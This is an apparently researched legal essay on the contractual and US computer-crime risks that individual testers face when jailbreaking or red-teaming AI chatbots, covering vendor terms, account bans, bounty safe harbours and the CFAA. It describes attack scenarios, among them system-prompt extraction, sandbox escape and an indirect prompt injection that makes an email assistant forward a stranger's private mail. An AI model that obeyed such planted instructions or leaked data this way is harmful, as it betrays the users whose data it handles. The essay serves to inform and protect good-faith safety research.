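OpenAI also forbids developers and businesses to bypass its safeguards or reverse engineer its services, and its *Europe Terms of Use* repeat the consumer prohibitions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found comparable bans in the policies of Google, Meta and the image-generation company Midjourney.

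Even careful testers can breach the extraction clauses. Checking a repair may take 300 tries, and scripting them on a chatbot's website breaches both companies' consumer terms. Anthropic allows automated access with an API key, a credential that lets a program use the model directly, but a jailbreak sent this way still breaches the Usage Policy.

None of the clauses in the table mentions system prompts. OpenAI could argue that a system prompt is one of its "underlying components". Anthropic's reverse-engineering clause fits less well, because a system prompt is already in human-readable form. If either company objected to someone extracting a prompt, it would probably have a stronger case under its ban on bypassing safeguards.

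Two of Anthropic's other rules could surprise a finder. Customers may not use its services in a way that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms", with no exception for accurate criticism. Read literally, this rule could cover a careful test that led to an embarrassing news story. The Usage Policy also forbids using Claude to get around the guardrails or terms of other services, so someone who asks Claude to help jailbreak ChatGPT may break both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules.

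### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty is a warning or losing the account. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic added warnings to its list of sanctions in the November version of its policy. Users can appeal to OpenAI through its support team and to Anthropic through a process described in its support centre.

If the appeal fails, a legal claim over the account is worth little. OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Anthropic sets the same limit but counts only the previous six months. Where the law allows these limits, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if they proved the ban was a mistake.

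A ban also makes it harder to follow up on a report. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account, so a banned finder has no permitted way to check whether a flaw marked "resolved" has been fixed. People who use the same account for their job or studies have more to lose than the subscription fee.

The vendor could also claim damages for breach of contract, but it would have to show what the breach cost. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot in her own session uses a little computing power, which she may already have paid for. The vendor might also claim for the hours its staff spent investigating, or for customers it lost after she published. She could answer that the flaw was in the vendor's product and that the vendor needed to investigate it anyway. California law governs both companies' US consumer terms, and it doesn't allow contract damages unless the nature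 and origin of the loss are clearly ascertainable.

Under Anthropic's terms, customers agree that "it would be difficult to determine the damages" from a breach of the rules on use, and that an injunction, a court order to stop, would be the best remedy. They also give up the right to demand that Anthropic prove actual damage before getting one. OpenAI normally requires arbitration but exempts requests for injunctions to stop abuse of its services. An injunction would matter much less to somebody who had already stopped testing than to somebody who intended to continue.

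Anthropic's indemnity clause should worry hobbyists most. Individual users agree to cover the company's losses, including reasonable legal fees, from any actual or alleged breach of the terms. OpenAI asks this only of businesses and organisations. Courts often read indemnities as covering claims by outsiders, not disputes between the contracting parties, so it is unclear how much Anthropic could recover from a finder it sued. But legal fees could easily exceed any damage the test had done, and few hobbyists could afford to contest the question in court.

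### Testing a shop's chatbot

Suppose a shoe shop's customer-service chatbot runs on Claude, and a visitor to the shop's website types in a jailbreak. Two contracts are relevant, and the visitor may not have signed either.

One contract is between the visitor and the shop. The shop's website terms may forbid misuse of the chatbot, but they bind her only if she accepted them. A link at the bottom of the page is often not enough to establish acceptance. The other contract is between the shop and Anthropic. She isn't a party to it, so Anthropic would struggle to sue her for breaking it.

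However, Anthropic states that its Usage Policy applies to the end users of products built on Claude. That statement alone probably doesn't bind the visitor if she has never agreed to the policy. But if she has her own Claude account, she accepted the policy as part of the consumer terms. Anthropic could then argue that what she typed on the shop's website broke her own contract with Anthropic, and close her account.

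OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the shop more responsible for its visitors' behaviour. A company that builds on OpenAI's models must ensure that its end users use the models only as OpenAI's documentation allows. If the shop's chatbot ran on GPT, the visitor's test could put the shop in breach, which gives it a reason to treat her as a threat even if she was trying to help.

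Businesses can also set up agents inside ChatGPT. A person who tests one has usually accepted OpenAI's terms directly, but the agent may also connect to the business's own systems, which have separate terms. Under OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, testing of MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, must comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

A careful finder would need permission from both companies. The shop can allow tests of its website but can't waive Anthropic's rules. Anthropic can authorise tests of Claude, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that other companies own or run. The hobbyist with the email assistant is in a similar position, except that she has an account with the small company and has probably accepted its terms.

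GitHub's own bounty programme partly solves this problem. Before GitHub passes the substance of a report to an affected third party, it tells the finder and gets the third party to commit not to take legal action against the finder. It reveals the finder's identity only with written permission. If the shoe shop did the same before contacting Anthropic, which would take one email, the visitor would be much safer.

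### How often do vendors enforce the terms?

The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, an artist who investigated whether Midjourney copied existing images. He and Gary Marcus published the results in January 2024 as evidence of a "visual plagiarism problem". According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions could soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

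Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action. It warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The paper's account of the suspensions comes partly from Southen, who was suspended and is one of its 23 authors, but the threat was in Midjourney's published terms.

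In September 2024, OpenAI took the milder step of warning users who had tried to get its new o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning, the text it generates before answering. Its safety bounty now covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, so similar probing might earn a reward today.

Longpre and colleagues also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, another chatbot company, had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, and found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk in October 2024, Longpre said that people had lost accounts "in many companies and cases". We can't estimate the risk of a ban even roughly from these reports, because they don't include how many finders test, how many lose their accounts, or how many get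 them back.

Lax enforcement doesn't amount to permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both state that failing to enforce a term now does not waive their right to enforce it later.

The uncertainty seems to affect what people study. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who chose tamer subjects or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models because they could download and test them on their own machines, without an account that could be banned. These discussions left out people whom the rules had deterred altogether, so they may understate the effect. In a later policy memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre described the situation as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

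The 2024 paper's nearest AI example of a lawsuit over research is a defence OpenAI raised when The New York Times sued it over copyright. OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

### Protection from lawsuits and protection from bans

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies' policies in early 2024. The table shows the parts that matter most to an individual finder.

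| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model-safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Allowed adversarial tests, with no explicit legal promise | No | No | No |
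| Google | None recorded | No | In part | No |
| Inflection | None recorded | No | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None recorded | No | No | Yes |

As far as the researchers knew, Midjourney suspended accounts most often, yet it had an appeals process, so having one is weak evidence of how a company treats testers. Cohere took an unusually simple approach. Its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks, provided that testers reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

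The paper proposes two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which the company would promise not to sue good-faith testers under the CFAA or the part of American copyright law that restricts bypassing technical protections. The company would also waive any conflicting terms for the research and, if somebody else sued the tester, make known that the tester had acted in good faith.

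A technical safe harbour protects the tester's account. The vendor would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to restrict research because the results might be against its interests. Without a technical safe harbour, a vendor that had promised not to sue could still end the research by closing the account.

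In return, researchers would accept the usual duties of a bug bounty, such as staying in scope, reporting promptly, keeping to an agreed embargo and deleting any personal data they find. The important change is that these duties would apply to research on any model output the company's usage policy forbids, including research on jailbreaks.

In a March 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, eight of the authors announced an open letter calling for both protections. The researchers, practitioners and advocates who signed it could ask companies for commitments but not impose them.

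In late January 2024, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors thought the scope was still unclear. They had emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research but received no reply.

Anthropic has since added an appeals process and a paid programme for approved jailbreak testers, but it still decides for itself who is acting in good faith. A year after the letter, the industry had made modest progress. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

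### Reading three safe harbours

On 20 January, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for AI testing. HackerOne lists the memo by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations behind it. Companies that run programmes on the platform have to opt in by changing a setting, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour, for conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes.

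HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers people based on what they do, so a hobbyist can qualify without a university or employer. The work must be good-faith testing of a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve safety or security. That definition is broad enough to include jailbreaks. But the finder must report the research to the company while its programme is active, so someone who goes straight to the press can't rely on the safe harbour. Someone who refuses to hand over findings without payment may also lose its protection.

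The statement doesn't settle who judges good faith. HackerOne's accompanying guide, *Safe Harbor*, says that a company should not decide this alone and may not withdraw protection retroactively. It adds that if the two sides disagree, they should look to established good practice. These principles are sensible, but a finder would be safer if they were in the statement.

Anthropic, by contrast, promises in the 7 May 2026 version of its HackerOne bounty policy not to pursue legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It generally presumes good faith if they keep to those rules. Reports made under an earlier version of the policy stay subject to that version. The AI safe harbour field is blank in HackerOne's record of the May 2026 version, so Anthropic had apparently not adopted that safe harbour.

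#### Does an out-of-scope jailbreak lose protection?

A jailbreak can be ineligible for a reward and still have legal protection, depending on the policy's wording. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks but promised safe harbour for research on model issues, as long as the research followed the policy.

Anthropic's protection is much less certain. Its 2025 disclosure policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and its 2026 bounty policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. In both policies, Anthropic also invites people to email it jailbreaks with enough detail to reproduce them. A finder could argue that the company can't fairly invite a report and then punish the test that produced it. That argument is reasonable but weaker than a written promise, and the Usage Policy requires authorisation before the test. People Anthropic accepts into its model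 safety programme have that authorisation and free access to a version of the model set aside for approved testing.

Under HackerOne's safe harbour standard, a tester's protection probably depends on whether the company has excluded the product or only the type of finding. Adopting the safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope, which HackerOne defines by the products the programme includes. A jailbreak of a listed chatbot should therefore be protected even if the company doesn't pay for jailbreaks, but a test of an unlisted product may not be.

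#### Does the promise override the terms?

HackerOne's statement exempts good-faith research from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it, but only "on a limited basis". It also rules out taking legal action against the finder or reporting them. It does not expressly promise to keep an account open or restore one. A finder could argue that a company shouldn't ban someone under a rule it has waived, but the paper's technical safe harbour would make that argument unnecessary.

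OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules state that they take precedence over other agreements in a conflict. This should allow a protected tester to bypass safeguards despite the ban in the consumer terms. The 2026 Terms of Use make this slightly less certain, because they state that they are the entire agreement and replace earlier ones, except for service-specific terms. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI authorise research in one document and penalise it under another, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by mentioning its safe harbour in the consumer terms.

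Anthropic promises not to take legal action against finders who qualify for its safe harbour, but it doesn't waive its terms of service, so those finders could still lose their accounts.

#### Who else can take action?

A company can give up only its own legal claims. HackerOne says that a company adopting its safe harbour can't authorise tests of third parties' systems, and that third parties aren't bound by it. If a test exposed a customer's email, the customer could still sue.

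The framework protects security firms only from the company that adopts it. This protection is valuable, but narrower than Rob Enderle, an industry analyst, described. He said the framework would shield security firms from much of the liability if something went wrong, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*.

A safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors either, because they act for the state and can bring charges without the company's agreement. The company can promise not to report the finder, and its permission may help show that the access was authorised. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposal covers only civil liability. Some material is illegal to generate even for a test, and they recommend that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, legal protection for testing that involves it.

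### Would misusers claim to be researchers?

One objection to a safe harbour is that anyone caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be testing the vendor's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on what the person did, judged afterwards. Someone who never reported the jailbreak, or who used the output to hurt people, would have broken the safe harbour's rules and would not be protected.

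This answer works well for lawsuits, which happen after the event anyway, but it is less convincing for bans, because vendors suspend accounts partly to stop attacks in progress. An attacker could also report one jailbreak to look respectable and keep a better one for private use.

The paper therefore suggests that researchers register before they start, giving their names, affiliations and API key, the forbidden subjects they plan to test, and a timetable. If the vendor's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account as usual if they found none. If they found one, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, that the activity matched the plan, and that there was no sign of a breach of the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in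 perhaps 30 days.

Vendors could also let universities or nonprofits approve researchers. Each institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. These institutions would have less reason than the vendor to favour friendly researchers, although a vendor could still choose friendly institutions.

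Both systems would make it harder to invent a research project after getting caught. Unfortunately, they would also exclude most hobbyists. Under the registration scheme, someone with no institution would fail the affiliation test however carefully they worked, and the vendor could still suspend them. Longpre and colleagues want wider participation, but this part of their proposal would mainly widen it among academics and established nonprofits.

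Anthropic's conventional bug bounty shows that registration doesn't have to depend on an employer. Participants must open their test accounts with an email address from HackerOne and attach their HackerOne username to the requests they send, so Anthropic can identify who sent them and look up that person's record. A vendor could register jailbreak testers the same way, limiting the number of tests for newcomers and allowing more freedom to people who have submitted good reports. A determined attacker could still register, but would leave a record connecting them to the tests.

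Vendors should set different conditions for legal protection and protection from bans. A vendor would rarely gain much from suing a hobbyist, so it gives up little by promising not to sue good-faith testers, and it should offer that promise to everyone who follows the rules. Protection from bans carries more risk, so vendors can reasonably require registration for it, provided that people without an institution can register too. For the most dangerous subjects, a separate version of the model, like the one Anthropic gives its approved testers, is probably better still, because the vendor can then monitor ordinary accounts strictly without banning the people it has asked to attack the model.

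## Can testing a live AI service be a computer crime in the United States?

A vendor's safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors, who would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from the 1980s, against a tester. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot in her own account has probably not broken it. The risk grows if her test gets into parts of the vendor's systems closed to customers, or if she carries on after the vendor has told her to leave. It is greatest if the test reaches someone else's data. No American court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak violates the CFAA, so lawyers have to reason from cases about police databases, social networks and online shopping.

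### What the CFAA forbids

The offence most relevant to testers, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and by doing so obtains information from a protected computer. Courts have held that practically any computer connected to the internet is protected, so a hosted chatbot qualifies.

"Without authorization" describes an outsider with no right to be in the system. "Exceeds authorized access" describes an insider who may enter the system but obtains or alters information in it that she isn't entitled to. A person with a ChatGPT account is an insider, so the second phrase is usually the relevant one.

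Section 1030(a)(5) deals separately with damage, which the CFAA defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

| Offence | What the person did | Usual maximum sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded it, and obtained information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases, such as access for financial gain |
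| Intentional damage | Knowingly sent a program, information, code or command, and intentionally caused unauthorised damage | 10 years if a listed harm resulted, otherwise 1 |
| Reckless damage | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage | 5 years if a listed harm resulted, otherwise 1 |
| Damage and loss | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss, even by accident | 1 year |

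The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, and damage to ten or more computers in a year. Repeat offenders face longer sentences. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the overall penalty range as 1 to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

The last two offences apply only to people with no authorisation at all, so they don't cover an account holder who crashes something by mistake, at least until the vendor withdraws her access. A bounty programme authorises the tests within its scope, but under the financial-gain rule, someone who tests outside it in the hope of a reward might face a maximum sentence of five years instead of one.

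The CFAA also lets victims sue. A company usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, and the cost of responding to an incident can count. At $100 an hour for staff time, 50 hours of investigation is enough. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court suggested that "loss" should mean technological harm, such as corrupted files, which might exclude the cost of repairing a reported flaw. According to *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022), lower courts had followed that suggestion only where their precedents already defined loss narrowly. In some courts, therefore, a vendor could count what it spent responding to a report as the loss it needs to sue the person who reported the flaw.

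### Van Buren, hiQ and the meaning of a gate

Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a computer owner's rules was enough to exceed authorised access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) gave someone who queries a machine-learning system as an example of an insider to whom this phrase could apply. Lower courts had already begun to resist the view that breaking the rules was enough. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, academics wanted to test employment websites for discrimination by giving them false information, which the sites' terms prohibited. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in 2020 that this would not be a crime under the CFAA.

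The Supreme Court considered the question in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. He used his valid login for a police database to look up a licence plate for money, in an FBI sting. His department allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access. The Court ruled in his favour six to three, as the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* recounts.

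Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or can't enter a computer system, and the same applies to particular areas within it, such as a file, folder or database. If the gate is up, meaning the person can enter, doing so for a bad reason isn't hacking. Van Buren could already reach the licence-plate records, so his search broke the department's policy but not the CFAA. The Court warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

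In a footnote to Van Buren, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access, or whether contracts and policies can too. A vendor can write almost the same rule either way. "You may use this chatbot, but not to jailbreak it" restricts how a customer uses the service, and Van Buren suggests that breaking it isn't a federal crime. "You may not access the parts of this model that discuss weapons" is worded as a restriction on access. If contract terms can limit access, vendors could word their terms to make much of the conduct that Van Buren excluded a federal crime again.

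The following year, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the test to public web pages in hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn. hiQ had been collecting information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. The court held that this was unlikely to be access "without authorization" because there was no gate. However, hiQ later lost under contract law because the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes.

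The hiQ ruling helps a visitor who tests a shoe shop's public chatbot without an account. A letter from the shop telling her to stop might not make her next visit unauthorised. In L'Occitane v. Zimmerman Reed, a federal court in California found that a company could not revoke access to its public website by letter alone when it had put up no technological barriers, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim* (2024).

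### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

The CFAA has no exemption for research. In May 2022 the Justice Department partly filled the gap by telling federal prosecutors to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and do so in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use the results mainly to make that type of product, or the people who use it, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't count.

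Under the policy, prosecutors also should not treat a breach of a public website's terms alone as unauthorised access. But the department regards a person as unauthorised once an owner has clearly revoked their permission in writing.

The policy applies less clearly to jailbreaks, because it refers to security flaws and several vendors say a jailbreak isn't one. A prosecutor could use a vendor's bounty rules to argue that a jailbreaker wasn't doing security research. The jailbreaker could answer that CERT/CC has published jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, and that the policy covers work to improve safety as well as security.

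The Justice Department's policy probably still stands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, still cited "changes in federal policy" as progress in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), and there has been no sign of a withdrawal since. However, the policy only instructs the department's own lawyers. The department can change it at any time, and defendants can't enforce it in court. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who apply their own states' laws, or companies, which can sue under the CFAA without anyone's approval.

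No one is known to have been prosecuted in the United States for jailbreaking a model in good faith. The best-known civil suits over model manipulation, by Microsoft and the medical AI company OpenEvidence, involved stolen credentials and commercial rivals rather than hobbyists. The lack of prosecutions is reassuring, but it doesn't settle whether the law allows such testing, and prosecutors have pursued good-faith researchers over conventional security flaws in the past.

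### Is a model's refusal a gate?

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) provide one of the few detailed legal analyses of this question in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* They count jailbreaks as prompt injection and conclude that "a reasonable case can be made" that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when the tester acts in good faith. They also think *Van Buren* leaves room for courts to disagree.

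The legal question depends largely on whether a language model has separate "areas", as a computer has folders. Albert and colleagues describe safety filters that check the user's message before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user. A vendor could argue that either filter, or the model's own refusal, is a gate and that the forbidden subjects are an area behind it.

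In *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) argues that prompt injection is a crime because it makes a model disregard its built-in restrictions and gives the attacker access to parts of the AI that its developers did not authorise. Kilovaty would, however, reserve prosecution for a limited set of harmful and dangerous cases. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues instead that, after Van Buren, the CFAA covers only hacking to gain access a person doesn't have, not misuse of a site they may lawfully enter.

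The narrower view is more convincing for an ordinary jailbreak. A login page admits or blocks people based on who they are, whereas a refusal usually depends on what the person asked and how they phrased it, and the same person may get an answer on the next try. A prosecutor could reply that an unreliable barrier is still a barrier. But the CFAA's definition concerns information "in the computer", and a jailbroken model normally composes its answer on the spot instead of retrieving a hidden file.

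This last argument is weaker for memorised text, such as the training data that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT, because a court could more easily regard it as information that was already in the computer. Separate filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, also look more like gates than a model's own refusals do, because they are distinct programs between the user and the answer. Even so, they control what the service outputs to a customer who already has access.

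Persuasion may also seem an odd form of "access", which the Supreme Court described as entering a system or part of one. Under that description, the legal risk depends more on what the model can reach than on how clever the prompt is. Someone who types a message to a chatbot has entered the service with the vendor's permission. If the model can only write text, persuading it takes them no further. But if the model can open a database or a mailbox, a successful prompt may get them into a system they could never have entered themselves.

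Albert and colleagues also consider a free-speech defence, since most prompts are ordinary language. They ask whether it should matter if an attack is plain English, a strange phrase, computer code or art. This defence would probably fail on its own, because people also commit fraud with ordinary words, but it gives a court another reason to read the CFAA narrowly.

### Amazon v. Perplexity: who enters when an agent does the work?

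Testers increasingly work with agents, and the most important ruling so far on whose access counts when an agent acts for a user came in a recent dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent.

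In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which a company had used Facebook with the permission of Facebook's users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords. Power Ventures therefore needed permission from both the users and Facebook. By the same reasoning, Amazon's customers could not give the assistant access to their accounts against Amazon's wishes.

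The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals.

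The ruling is narrow. The court wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left Amazon free to restrict users through its terms of service. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that many agents, including ChatGPT's, run on the provider's computers instead of the user's. The court left open whether a provider's control over such an agent could count as access. Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. That is a better test than where the software runs, since a customer usually can't tell where it runs.

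The case is now back in the district court. Amazon petitioned the full Ninth Circuit for a rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can show that the browser doesn't work as the court described, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long.

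The ruling could also work against a hobbyist who sends an agent to test a product. If the agent is only a tool, she is probably the person who accessed the system. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) makes this point but notes that the CFAA requires intentional access. When agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, commentators doubted that charges would follow, partly because no human had decided to break in. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) still expects that prosecutors will have to confront such questions. A hobbyist who had instructed her agent to get past another company's login could not argue that no human had decided to break in.

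### Six tests, from least to most exposed

#### A jailbreak in one's own account

Suppose the hobbyist pays for a chatbot and gets it to answer a question its vendor forbids. The case against her is that she knowingly defeated a safeguard, obtained information she wasn't entitled to, and broke terms she had accepted. But she used her own login, reached no other customer's data and left the model unchanged for everyone else.

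Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, advise that there is no violation when a researcher accesses only what is public or open to credentials validly issued to that researcher. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) quotes this advice but still calls the CFAA's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question". To convict, a court would have to accept the weakest form of the gate argument. A civil claim would also require $5,000 in losses from one customer's conversation, so the vendor is much more likely to close her account.

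#### Extracting a system prompt

Extracting a system prompt fits the language of the CFAA better than getting a jailbroken answer does. The operator wrote and stored the prompt in advance and chose not to show it to customers, often for competitive reasons. Someone who extracts it obtains a particular text they know they weren't supposed to see.

On the other hand, the model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, so it is hard to find a gate between them. Microsoft's statement that extracting a system prompt isn't a vulnerability would also help anyone who tested a Microsoft product. If the model invented the text, as DeepSeek said of the example in Kuszmar's report, the tester hasn't obtained the operator's information.

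Criminal charges seem unlikely, but the prompt may have commercial value, which would give the operator more reason to sue than an ordinary jailbreak would. The risk would be much higher if the prompt contained a password and the tester used it.

#### An injection that only one's own assistant reads

When the hobbyist tested the email assistant, the doctored message, the forwarded note and both addresses were her own. If an agent's user is the one who accesses the system, as in Amazon v. Perplexity, she also had the right to access that inbox.

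The company could argue that she made its software do something the company had tried to prevent, on servers she didn't own. It might also cite the offence of intentional damage, which covers anyone who knowingly sends a "command" and intends it to impair data or a system. Forwarding one harmless note impairs nothing. The argument would be more serious if her message set off a loop that sent thousands of emails and slowed the service. If that was an accident, it still wouldn't be intentional damage, but the cost of cleaning up could count towards a civil claim.

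#### Running code on the vendor's machines

Many chatbots can write a program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the vendor provides. A customer who runs code there, even foolish code, is using the service as intended. She could argue that the vendor has given her access to anything it leaves readable there.

This argument fails if the code escapes the sandbox and reads files on the vendor's internal network. She has then entered a separate area behind a technical barrier, which is close to the Supreme Court's description of exceeding authorised access. It makes little difference that she asked for the code in English. Vendors also treat such a flaw as an ordinary security bug, so she can't easily claim she was only testing what the chatbot would say.

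The tester's knowledge can be important here because models sometimes make up the output of commands they haven't run. Someone who honestly believes she is looking at an imaginary file system may not have intended to access a real one. Once she realises the files are real, continuing to explore looks intentional. If she stops there and reports the flaw, she is in a far better position under both the CFAA and the Justice Department's policy.

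#### Returning under a new account after a ban

A banned customer may only need to type an old prompt to test whether the vendor has fixed a flaw. The legal risk comes from the ban, which may have changed her from a customer who had broken a rule into an outsider with no authorisation. Under Power Ventures, continued access after a clear written revocation is unauthorised, and the same is true under the Justice Department's policy.

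She also loses the protection that account holders have against two of the damage offences. Because she has no authorisation, she could be committing a crime if her test breaks something through recklessness or even by accident.

A researcher who opens a new account after a ban can best argue that the vendor closed only her old account, left registration open to the public, and then gave her valid credentials. An automated notice about an account may not make clear that its owner is barred from the service. L'Occitane suggests that a company has to do more than object, although that case concerned a website with no login. The argument is much weaker against Anthropic, whose terms forbid banned users from returning through another account, and weaker still if she gave a false name to get past the ban. She could avoid the problem by getting the vendor's written permission to retest.

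#### An injection that reaches another person's data

Now suppose the hobbyist sends the doctored message to a stranger, whose assistant forwards private mail to her. She has obtained information from an inbox she had no right to open. The inbox belongs to someone else and sits behind a login, so there is little doubt that the gate is closed.

The hobbyist's most interesting defence is that she never accessed the stranger's inbox. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that indirect prompt injection falls into a gap in cybercrime law, since an attack may require only a sentence that an agent reads, without a stolen password. Here, the stranger's assistant opened the mail with the stranger's permission. If an agent's access belongs to its user, as the Ninth Circuit held, then perhaps the stranger accessed the inbox and the hobbyist only sent an email. The damage offence doesn't neatly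 fill this gap either, because copying a message impairs neither the message nor the mail system.

A court would probably reject this defence. The CFAA still applies to someone who emails a virus, even though the recipient's computer runs it. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the users wanted the assistant to shop for them, whereas the stranger never asked for the mail to be forwarded. If the assistant is a tool, the hobbyist was the one using it when it forwarded the mail.

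A friend's consent would remove much of the legal risk, but perhaps not all of it. The friend can share their own mail, but the company controls its servers, and Power Ventures suggests that a tester may need permission from both. Without anyone's consent, even a careful tester would struggle to qualify under the Justice Department's policy, because it would be hard to argue that reading a stranger's mail was designed to avoid harm.

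### State computer-crime laws

Every state has its own computer-crime law, and a finder could be subject to the law of the state where she lives, the state where the vendor operates, or both. Some of these laws are broader than the CFAA.

California's law is especially important because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. It defines access to include causing input to, or data processing with, a computer's logical or memory functions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Sending a prompt easily fits that definition. A company that suffers a loss can also sue without reaching the $5,000 threshold. But a tester breaks the law only if she acted without permission. In Oracle v. Rimini Street (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that taking data by a forbidden method does not break California's law if the person was generally allowed to take it. This helps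 someone who violates the vendor's terms by running a scripted test on her own account, but not someone who extracts data she was never allowed to have.

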